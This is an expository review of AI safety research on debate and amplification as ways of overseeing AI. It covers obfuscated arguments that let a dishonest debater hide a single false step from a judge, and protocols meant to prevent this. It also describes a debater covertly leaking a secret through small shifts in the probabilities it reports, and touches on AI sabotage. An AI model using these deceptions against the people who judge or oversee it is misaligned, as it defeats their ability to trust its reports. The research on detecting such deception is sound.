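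Their version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Bob has to defend a false statement *F*. He picks a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, such as "the coin under this cup landed heads" when neither debater has looked. He then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If the coin landed heads, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If it landed tails, the first claim is false and the second counts as true under the rules of logic. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and Alice can't tell which.

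Bob can split any claim *C* again using another unknown statement *B*. He claims that *B* implies *C*, and that if *B* implies *C*, then *C* is true. If *C* is true, both claims are true, but if *C* is false, exactly one is true. After ten rounds, Bob has 1,024 claims and only one is false. As far as Alice can tell, each has a 99.9% chance of being true. In a real debate, Bob would use difficult facts about physics instead of coins.

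Random checks are not much help when a single flaw can ruin an argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 different steps has a 10% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. Training repeats the game many times, so developers could still deter Bob by penalizing him heavily in the one debate in ten where the judge finds the flaw. But if the argument has a billion steps, 100 checks find the flaw in only one debate in ten million, and training may never reach that debate. An argument whose conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes is much safer. If it takes 50 bad steps to ruin a 1,000-step argument, 100 checks will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

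The judge can't reject every long argument that a single mistake could ruin, because honest arguments can also have this weakness. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about the physics questions, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. By the time the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their probabilities were at most about as far apart as 96% and 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

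A commenter suggested that Alice could start a debate about whether Bob's argument was of this kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but her reasons might be hard to justify. An expert who has solved many physics problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels likely to get messy. A judge without that experience cannot check that feeling.

### What the researchers withdrew

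Barnes and Christiano wrote that they now considered their earlier hope "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater could have verified. For debaters that run in polynomial time, the limit is the complexity class MA (short for Merlin and Arthur), instead of PSPACE or NEXP. Merlin, who can compute anything, gives Arthur a proof of practical length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly using random choices. MA is therefore NP with some randomness added, so in theory, debate between realistic players can settle little more than direct judging can.

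In practice, the difference could still be large, because an AI can check much more than a person can. Another commenter proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported sentence from it. The reply was that this would work only if the argument was short enough to write down, and that it was close to how debate might run in practice. An AI may be able to write down an argument with a million steps, which is far too long for a person. Barnes and Christiano gave up hope only for arguments that are too large even for the AI.

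Researchers had confused being able to check any given step of an argument with being able to find the step that is wrong. A debater with unlimited computing power who can check any step can also find the wrong one, so the theorems gave nobody a reason to separate the two abilities. But a real debater, Alice, may know that a conclusion is false and understand every step that leads to it, and still have no idea which step to attack.

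Researchers can now say when a large argument deserves trust. It must either be one in which a capable opponent with limited time would find any flaw, or one that stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano also pointed out that experts can reasonably be 90% sure of many things they could never prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes partly from experience and from concepts the layperson doesn't have.

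This negative result is better than "the debates didn't work" because it identifies the step that failed and predicts trouble for other methods that judge a large argument by looking at parts of it, including amplification. It did not provide a way round the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to find one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

### How much of this was new

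Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out the general problem years earlier, that the best strategy in a debate might take too much computation to find. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had described a related problem in a simplified mathematical model, where a dishonest debater makes a plausible claim that takes a long time to refute, and stalls until the judge "runs out of patience". More time to speak could let the honest debater win in that case, but it doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know what to say.

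According to Barnes and Christiano, the new observation was that a dishonest debater could often create this situation in an ordinary-language debate, and that doing so was hard to tell from honest play. A sceptic could therefore say that nobody had been confused, because the researchers knew that their theorems made an unrealistic assumption and wrongly guessed that it wouldn't matter much.

This is partly true, but the researchers' view of the problem also changed. In Barnes and colleagues' earlier account, arguments too large for either debater to check were the next in a list of problems, and the team had found a new rule for each previous one. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that no rule change would fix this one and that it needed a completely different approach. The objection could have been made in theory from the start, but the researchers gave up hope of finding such a rule only after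 trying to make debates work.

The evidence that such arguments come up often is much weaker than the evidence that they can exist. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people could produce them at will. The researchers had written several, looked them over and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice, but Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people. The team had also not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In free-text debates, it was less obvious that such arguments helped the liar, because the liar had easier tricks available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more confident than Barnes, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and may be where debates tend to end up in some settings. Irving has since said that later experiments were too weak to detect the problem.

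The example from logic is enough to establish that checking a step is different from finding the bad one, regardless of how often people manage to exploit the difference. Other researchers have also adopted the concept. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments as a remaining problem for debate, and Li and colleagues call them a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work. But these researchers already work on debate or closely related methods, so their adoption of the concept isn't evidence that it has changed how anyone else checks an AI's work.

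Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI-written analysis with 1,000 steps reaches a wrong conclusion. The reviewer checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. If a single bad step could have caused the wrong conclusion, the reviewer should still put the chance at 47%. If it would have taken at least 50 bad steps, the chance falls below 1%. The reviewer can work this out without running a debate, but first has to ask how many bad steps it would take to make the conclusion wrong.

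## Whether later debate theory settled the problem of hidden flaws

Theorists want a debate to be both sound, meaning that a false claim cannot win against an honest opponent, and complete, meaning that a true claim can win when somebody argues for it honestly. Soundness alone is not enough, because a judge who rejects every claim never accepts a false one but is useless. Since 2020, theorists have designed debates that are sound even when a dishonest debater uses obfuscated arguments. Completeness remains unsolved, because the guarantees cover only true claims that have a stable argument, and nobody has shown how many real questions have one.

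### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to ban arguments that are too long to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debaters with realistic computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob has time to go through every step, so Alice cannot hide a flaw from him. The debaters' work grows slightly faster than the length of the argument, while the amount of human judgement needed stays constant.

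Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to use only studies without clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version of the theorem needs an extra assumption because people's judgements vary, and small errors in many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. It assumes that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most *K* points. The amount of human judgement needed then depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument. Even if *K* is 1, though, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgement with the constants in the published protocol. A practical version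 could probably manage with far fewer, because theorists rarely try to make such constants small.

The bigger limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained that, for a large program, she would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. The 2023 paper left larger arguments as an open problem and named obfuscated arguments as an obstacle. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that people can trust only what a debater with limited computing power could verify. Doubly-efficient debate made that conclusion precise but did not revive their earlier hope that people could trust more.

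### Probabilities in place of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, lets Alice split up a claim without writing out the whole argument. Alice is the prover and may be lying. Bob is the estimator, and he no longer has to find her mistake. Alice states an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

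1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob says how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If Bob's probabilities for the parts don't match his earlier probability for the whole, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she got it wrong.
5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

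In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly. Alice again gains or loses points depending on how far off Bob's probability was and whether she named the right direction. Later rounds are worth more points, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

For example, suppose Alice says that a company's accounts are correct. There are three ledgers, and the accounts are correct only if all three are. Both debaters can see a bank balance that the judge can't. From it they can work out whether the accounts are correct. If the accounts are wrong, the debaters also know that exactly one ledger is wrong, but not which one. The judge has time to audit one ledger. The opening answer is worth up to 1 point, the comparison of Bob's probabilities up to 3, and the audit up to 9.

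If the accounts are wrong, Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%, so she doesn't get the opening point. He then says that exactly one of the three ledgers is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. Each ledger therefore has a two-thirds chance of being right, while the chance that all three are right is still 0%. Bob's answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She picks a ledger and says that two-thirds is too low. Two times out of three, the ledger is right and she gains 9 × 1/3 = 3 points. Otherwise, she loses 9 × 2/3 = 6 points. On average she gets nothing, and saying "too high" would do no better. If she had admitted that the accounts were wrong, she would have had the opening point.

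If the accounts are right, Bob could lie by giving exactly the same answers. Alice loses the opening point, but she knows every ledger is right. She can say "too low" about any of them and gain 3 points every time.

| Accounts | What Bob says | Opening answer | Comparison | Audit | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One ledger is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | All three are right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
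| Right | One ledger is wrong | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Alice claims that the accounts are right in every row. She gets at least 1 point if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and Bob does worse by lying. In the older game, Bob had to choose which ledger to challenge and would have had a one in three chance of catching Alice. After ten rounds of such splits, his chance would have been one in 59,049.

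### What the theorem needs from an argument

With three ledgers, an honest Alice can soon be distinguished from a dishonest one. But suppose her claim is true only if all of 1,000 ledgers are right. Bob can deny a true claim by saying that one unknown ledger is wrong, which implies that each has a 99.9% chance of being right. That estimate is only 0.1 percentage points too low for each ledger, so Alice gains very little from an audit. A dishonest Alice gains the same small amount 999 times out of 1,000 and loses heavily once. It would take thousands of debates to tell the two apart.

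An argument that can survive some mistakes works better. Suppose three people each work out the same total, and the claim stands if at least two of them are right. If all three are right, Bob can deny the claim outright only by saying that at least two are wrong, which gives each person at most a one-third chance of being right. That error is large enough for Alice to expose easily.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument that needs all three ledgers to be right has a ρ of 3, which is why the points tripled at each stage. The two-out-of-three argument has a ρ of 1.5, and the argument with 1,000 ledgers has a ρ of 1,000.

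Stability is therefore a matter of degree. With a higher ρ, training needs more debates before it can reliably reward honesty, and the number grows as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. For ten rounds, that power is about 58 when ρ is 1.5 and 59,049 when ρ is 3, the latter equal to the number of questions at the bottom of the whole tree.

Under the completeness theorem, if there is a stable argument and Alice can correctly answer every part of it, she can secure a minimum score against any Bob, however powerful. The soundness theorem doesn't require stability. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average score close to the score that matches her accuracy. If honesty is worth 1 point and Alice is right about 70% of questions, he can hold her to about 0.7 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for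 usefulness but not for safety. Without a stable argument for a true claim, the debate may reject the claim, but Alice doesn't gain by lying.

That safety guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the truth, which nobody has in a real case, so developers would have to hope that training produces him. The bound on his size also grows very quickly with the number of parts Alice splits a claim into. It contains a factor of 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

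Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the debaters are the same model or similar models, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the original definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each part given that other parts are true. These can be very different from the unconditional probabilities. In the ledger example, Bob gives each ledger a two-thirds chance of being right. But if the first is right, the second has only a one-half chance, and if the first two are right, the third has no chance. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became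 co-authors.

The mistake supports the case for formalising concepts. The requirement that an argument should not hinge on tiny changes in probability sounds the same in ordinary language before and after the correction, so researchers could discover only through the mathematics that it was the wrong requirement. The mistake also shows that researchers can be wrong about a concept that seems to have clarified a problem.

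### Whose confusion the theorem removed

The main dispute about what the protocol achieved took place in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the work for a general audience. Beth Barnes praised the technical work and called the formalisation "a big accomplishment", but didn't think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the title of the full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but they had not done so as of July 2026.

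Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked why the new protocol hadn't changed Barnes's views more. He suggested that Barnes may already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, but that most people who had heard of the problem had not, and should change their minds significantly. Barnes replied that it had always looked like a completeness problem, since ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness, and that the hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Barnes also said that the new protocol did not solve the examples in the original post.

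The 2020 post supports Barnes because it had already pointed out that a single mistake can also ruin an honest argument. This is a completeness problem, although Barnes and Christiano didn't use the word in the sense it has in the later theorems.

Some evidence also supports Pfau. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate describes the problem as a dishonest debater quickly producing an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute. Li and colleagues describe it in much the same way in 2026. These descriptions are accurate for the older rules, under which the dishonest debater can win. But someone who read only these descriptions could easily conclude that an honest debater must always find the flaw. The ledger example shows that this is false, because Bob's honest uncertainty can stop Alice from profiting.

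The theorem may have cleared up a confusion for people who knew about the problem second-hand, but not for Barnes. Nobody has surveyed those people, so Pfau's claim about most of them is a guess. The theorem also gave one set of rules that is sound for all arguments and complete for stable ones, and a number that measures how stable an argument is. Soundness alone would have been a weaker result, because a judge can achieve it by rejecting every argument.

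Barnes described two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things the debaters know have a short, stable argument. Barnes thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find, though perhaps rare. The other hope is a protocol that identifies when debaters would quickly know which part of an argument was wrong. Mathematicians have concepts that let them spot a bad lemma in a proof, but they have no comparable way to know which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. A judge who could distinguish these cases could trust some long, fragile arguments.

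### Stable arguments without the machinery

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026 that handles the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then works out how easily mistakes in the parts could reverse her conclusion. Alice loses immediately if they could reverse it too easily. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and the debate continues with that part.

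Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some claim, and counts 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers must not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them even if he knows nothing about the papers. But if Alice counts only 50, a single mistake would overturn the majority. If the rules allow a ρ of at most 4, she loses even if she is right.

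With a ρ of 4 and five rounds of such splits, Bob catches a false claim in at least one debate out of 1,024. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times gives a 95% chance of catching it, while the full tree has roughly 9.5 billion papers at the bottom. The earlier theorem would not help here, because the factor in its bound on Bob's size would have 90 digits for a split into 99 parts.

The new guarantee applies to every individual question, and Bob can follow the same strategy whatever Alice does. It also largely avoids the objection that Alice might know more than Bob, because her extra knowledge can't stop him from picking a bad part by chance. Bob therefore doesn't need carefully chosen probabilities for stable arguments. Random checks are enough if the rules exclude arguments where they would fail.

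This is arguably close to where the subject stood in 2020, when it was already clear that random checks work on arguments that can survive many mistakes. But Li and colleagues also proved that if every split has a ρ of at least 3 and the debate has ten rounds, no protocol can be right 95% of the time with fewer than about 53,000 human judgements. This is true even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it.

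Before this result, stability might have been needed only for one particular proof, and a cleverer protocol might have done without it. Theorists now know that better rules alone won't remove the difficulty, and that they would also have to drop one of the assumptions. One way would be to read human judgement like computer code, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They also suggest using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, which is close to Barnes's second hope. The theorems did move the difficulty into an assumption, but they also showed that no protocol could avoid that assumption under this model of human judgement.

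Robustness turns out to be more important than a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed in July that one AI can convince a judge by itself if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. If the result can withstand changes to up to 1% of them, the number of judgements needed is on the order of 100, multiplied by factors that depend on the method. They cite a proof by other researchers that no such method can work for every calculation that relies on a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all.

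Their method needs a description of the whole calculation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice produce the tree as the debate goes on, so neither result includes the other. But much the same property, stability, matters whether there is one AI or two. This is some of the best evidence in the theoretical work for the argument from deconfusion, because stability is worth understanding even for people who never intend to run a debate.

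### Results about other parts of debate

Two other papers from 2026 made no progress on obfuscated arguments, though they can easily look as if they did. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) is about how much of a debate the judge has to read. If Alice writes out a calculation with a billion elementary steps and Bob names one as wrong, the judge reads about 30 bits to find the step and three more to check it. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

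The judge's reading time therefore need not limit debate. But the general result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is wrong. The paper leaves debaters with limited power as an open problem, yet describes its theorem as strong theoretical support for debate as a practical method. That goes too far, because unlimited computing power is the same assumption that hid the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2018.

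*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) points out that a debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose true evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only whether a false claim wins.

They demonstrated the effect in doubly-efficient debate. Alice shifts each probability she reports slightly up or down, depending on a secret unrelated to the question. Small enough shifts hardly affect her chance of winning, but over many steps they reveal the secret. With *K* equal to 1, the theorem guarantees this only for shifts below about 0.04 percentage points per step, so revealing a single yes-or-no secret could take millions of steps. This is a small leak, although debate is meant for very long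 calculations.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial fix that lets Bob object to a steady drift over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets him detect shifts a tenth as large, but the judge has to do more checking. The fix limits only the trick they studied, and Alice could still use her choice of true statements in other ways.

### Whether real questions are stable

None of these papers measures how stable real arguments are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that ρ will be small where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in science and law. Chen and colleagues call their version of the assumption natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would not mean much. Li and colleagues say that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on vague human judgement at every step and would fail after one mistake. These are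 good reasons to prefer stable arguments, but they are not evidence that true claims usually have them.

With the first version of prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence, because mistakes cancel out in a majority vote. The July 2026 version no longer includes this theorem. Even if it holds under the corrected definition, a judge would still need a way to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, which Brown-Cohen and Irving listed as an open problem.

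Some of the theorists' own examples look unstable. The 2023 paper begins with legal contracts and mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Chen and colleagues also begin with a contract and say that somebody has to verify that every passage is correct. The claim that every passage is correct is false if even one is wrong, so it is as fragile as the claim about the 1,000 ledgers. Asking several people about each passage, as Chen and colleagues suggest for human judgement in general, protects against a careless reader but doesn't make a contract with one bad passage safe to sign.

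Many claims that matter for safety have the same form, for example that no part of a program has a security hole, or that an AI system never sabotages its work. A more stable claim, such as that at most 1% of the parts are faulty, can sometimes take the place of such a claim, but this helps only where some errors are acceptable.

Even a moderately stable argument can magnify small mistakes if it has many levels. With a ρ of 4, a 1% chance of error in each basic judgement could become 4% after one level, 16% after two and 64% after three. These are upper limits, and the real errors may be much smaller. But the protocols treat the judge's final answers as correct, so their guarantees don't cover human errors in those answers.

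Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions divide into claims that need precision, such as mathematical proofs, and claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A program could check the proofs, and debate would handle the rest. This would help with RSA-2048, but not with a contract, where every passage matters and people have to judge what each one means.

The little evidence from actual debates is somewhat discouraging. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out in 2020 were fragile, though Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. To measure how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested having models debate which theorems a textbook uses in a proof that the judge can't see. The debaters would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and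 he wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

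## What amplification research clarified and what it left confused

Amplification research has produced fewer theorems than debate research and more arguments about examples. Those arguments concern two questions. The first is whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces without losing ability or good intentions. Critics and defenders still disagree, but they can now say fairly exactly what they disagree about. The second is what it would mean for an overseer to know everything a model knows. Researchers have a much sharper version of this question than in 2018, but one word in it is still undefined.

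### A person consulting copies

HCH, Christiano's imagined person who answers questions with the help of copies, is the ideal that amplification tries to approximate. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, described a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. If H(*q*, *f*) is the answer Hugh gives to question *q* when he can consult a machine *f*, then HCH is a machine for which

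*f*(*q*) = H(*q*, *f*) for every *q*.

A commenter pointed out that many different machines probably satisfy this definition, and that some might be weird. In the extreme case where Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, every machine fits, including one that gives the same answer to every question. Limiting the number of levels avoids the problem. Hugh first answers alone, then with help from copies of himself who answered alone, then with help from copies who had that help, and so on, so each level determines the next. Amplification also builds up from the lowest level, so the ambiguity affects the ideal more than the training method.

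Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He also distinguished this ideal from versions that someone could build. A program could learn to predict what Hugh would say after consulting the program's own predictions, but the result could never be more capable than the program. Christiano did not know whether it would even be as capable, or whether it would still reflect Hugh's judgment. He noted that capability and faithfulness to Hugh's judgment conflict somewhat, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system safer but less capable.

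Researchers have since treated HCH as a definition of good judgement, as a system that would arguably be safe if somebody could build it, and as a mathematical model of computation. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. For example, nobody can build an infinite tree of people, but that doesn't matter if HCH is only a definition. As a model of computation, HCH is very powerful, because people following simple written rules can together run almost any computer program. This is also a reason to worry, since the people need not understand the program.

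### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's approach, and Christiano's replies appeared alongside it. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the approach.

Yudkowsky first challenged the idea that a group of well-meaning agents must be well-meaning as a whole. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person in a room who speaks only English but answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. The room as a whole seems to understand Chinese, though the person does not. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person also can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, training good people to operate the parts of a computer does not make the program it runs good.

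In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment as your AI trying to do what you want it to do. Every person in the tree could be intent aligned even if the tree as a whole was not.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was about ability. He imagined copies of somebody who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stops working when the day ends. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he doubted that any everyday comparison could explain the whole method well enough for somebody to use it. If no copy can understand the method, he argued, the copies must be running some larger program that does, without understanding it themselves, and their good intentions don't control what it does.

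Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems go wrong when something inside them optimises for a result that people don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, which would leave the original problem unsolved.

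A commenter later explained that the repetition matters because, at each step, people would use the most capable aligned system they had to train one only slightly more capable, so they would never have to align a very powerful system from scratch. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would certainly help with building one of 200, but that the first step might already need a learner powerful enough to develop harmful optimisation of its own.

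Yudkowsky was excited by one part of the approach, its use of imitation. If you train a program to solve a Rubik's Cube, you can easily check that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only the properties the person has. But he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. For example, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

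Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine a weaker agent's reasoning and find out whether the agent's actions had unwanted effects. He called this informed oversight, and said that a proof that it was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. Much of his later work is about what such an overseer would have to know.

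The exchange brought Christiano and Yudkowsky closer to agreeing on what was in dispute. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He traced their disagreement about ability to "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Yudkowsky listed conditions that would make him take the approach seriously, including that it should slow an AI down by about 20 times rather than a million. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. They still disagreed about how hard the problems were. Christiano's impression was that Yudkowsky thought them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he couldn't see why.

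They made less progress on good intentions. Both men rejected the simple claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole, which is a clarification for anyone who had relied on it. Christiano's replacement for that claim depends on recognising harmful optimisation spread over an enormous number of messages, and neither of them said how to do that.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a research nonprofit, used human participants to test whether a group can do complicated thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem. It called this idea factored cognition.

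In one experiment, people worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had five or ten minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next person. A participant told John Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless. People spent their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone.

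Rohin Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. For one of the harder puzzles, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, which meant over 1,500 people working ten minutes each. He was more hopeful about puzzles that one person could solve in 45 minutes.

By late 2019, Ought had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. In one design, a judge had to find out what a critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts who had seen the whole review gave different answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who chose between the experts' answers to it in the same way.

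Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Participants who had not read the review each judged one step without seeing the others, and each step had at least four judges. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

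Ought compared three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims came between the claim and the quotations, so there were about four steps to judge.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

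Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the trees helped somewhat. But these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each depth. The best rule at depth 2 accepted a step only if nearly all the judges gave it at least a 23% chance. A more ordinary rule, which required the median judge to give at least 75%, was right only 55% of the time. Ought called the performance "brittle" and said the results did not show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

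The judges' mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this difference, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is missing. Letting the second expert write their own objections might fix this.

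Another kind of mistake comes closer to a limit on splitting itself. A review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that together make it clear a film is avant-garde, without using the word, and no short quotation would show this. Similarly, one review called some activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students, but hints scattered through the review showed that they were adults.

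Larger trees might capture such cases, as Ought hoped, but its rule rejects a claim if any step is rejected, so larger trees are also more likely to reject true claims. If judges accept each sound step 95% of the time and err independently, a true claim passes 81% of the time with four steps and less than 1% of the time with 100. Larger trees would therefore need either much more reliable judges or a rule that tolerates some rejected steps.

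### Whether copies would do better than companies

In 2022, Wentworth published what he called a deliberately one-sided rant against trying to align AI by splitting up problems. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people knew that bureaucracies think poorly. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but that coordinating them is still difficult.

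Wentworth used the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law. He expected a business owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them would together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he didn't think they had found a general solution.

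He also described how a tree of honest people could go wrong. Someone far down the tree ignores their question and sends up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each person who reads it passes it on. An exponentially large tree could produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top may be those that people are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true.

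Wei Dai replied that economists explain the failures of organisations mainly by their members wanting different things, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that people can share a goal without knowing who needs what. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was trying to grab credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic whose residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they replaced the rules with a charge for each small unit of infection risk a resident took on. Everyone could then see from the charge how much a risk mattered to the others.

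Shah gave three reasons to expect more from AI copies than from office workers. The copies would have less politics. Developers could also work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And if each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.

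Wentworth accepted the point about training but thought that such an important advantage should be central to the proposals, and that people should test it on humans now. The point about size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah accepted that the competition between messages could become a major problem. When they compared what they were picturing, Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do far better than one Shah. Wentworth also thought a group of Wentworths would do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use very many of them.

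Other commenters helped narrow the question. One objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth agreed, but said the question was whether a group could succeed when no member did a large part of the work. He also accepted that people can split up many problems, such as making goods on a production line, but he claimed that alignment contains a huge number of subproblems and that the method would fail if even one of them couldn't be split. An engineer explained why a problem might be hard to split. On the engineer's teams, ten people had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding overlapped heavily, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The project would have failed if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, had replaced them.

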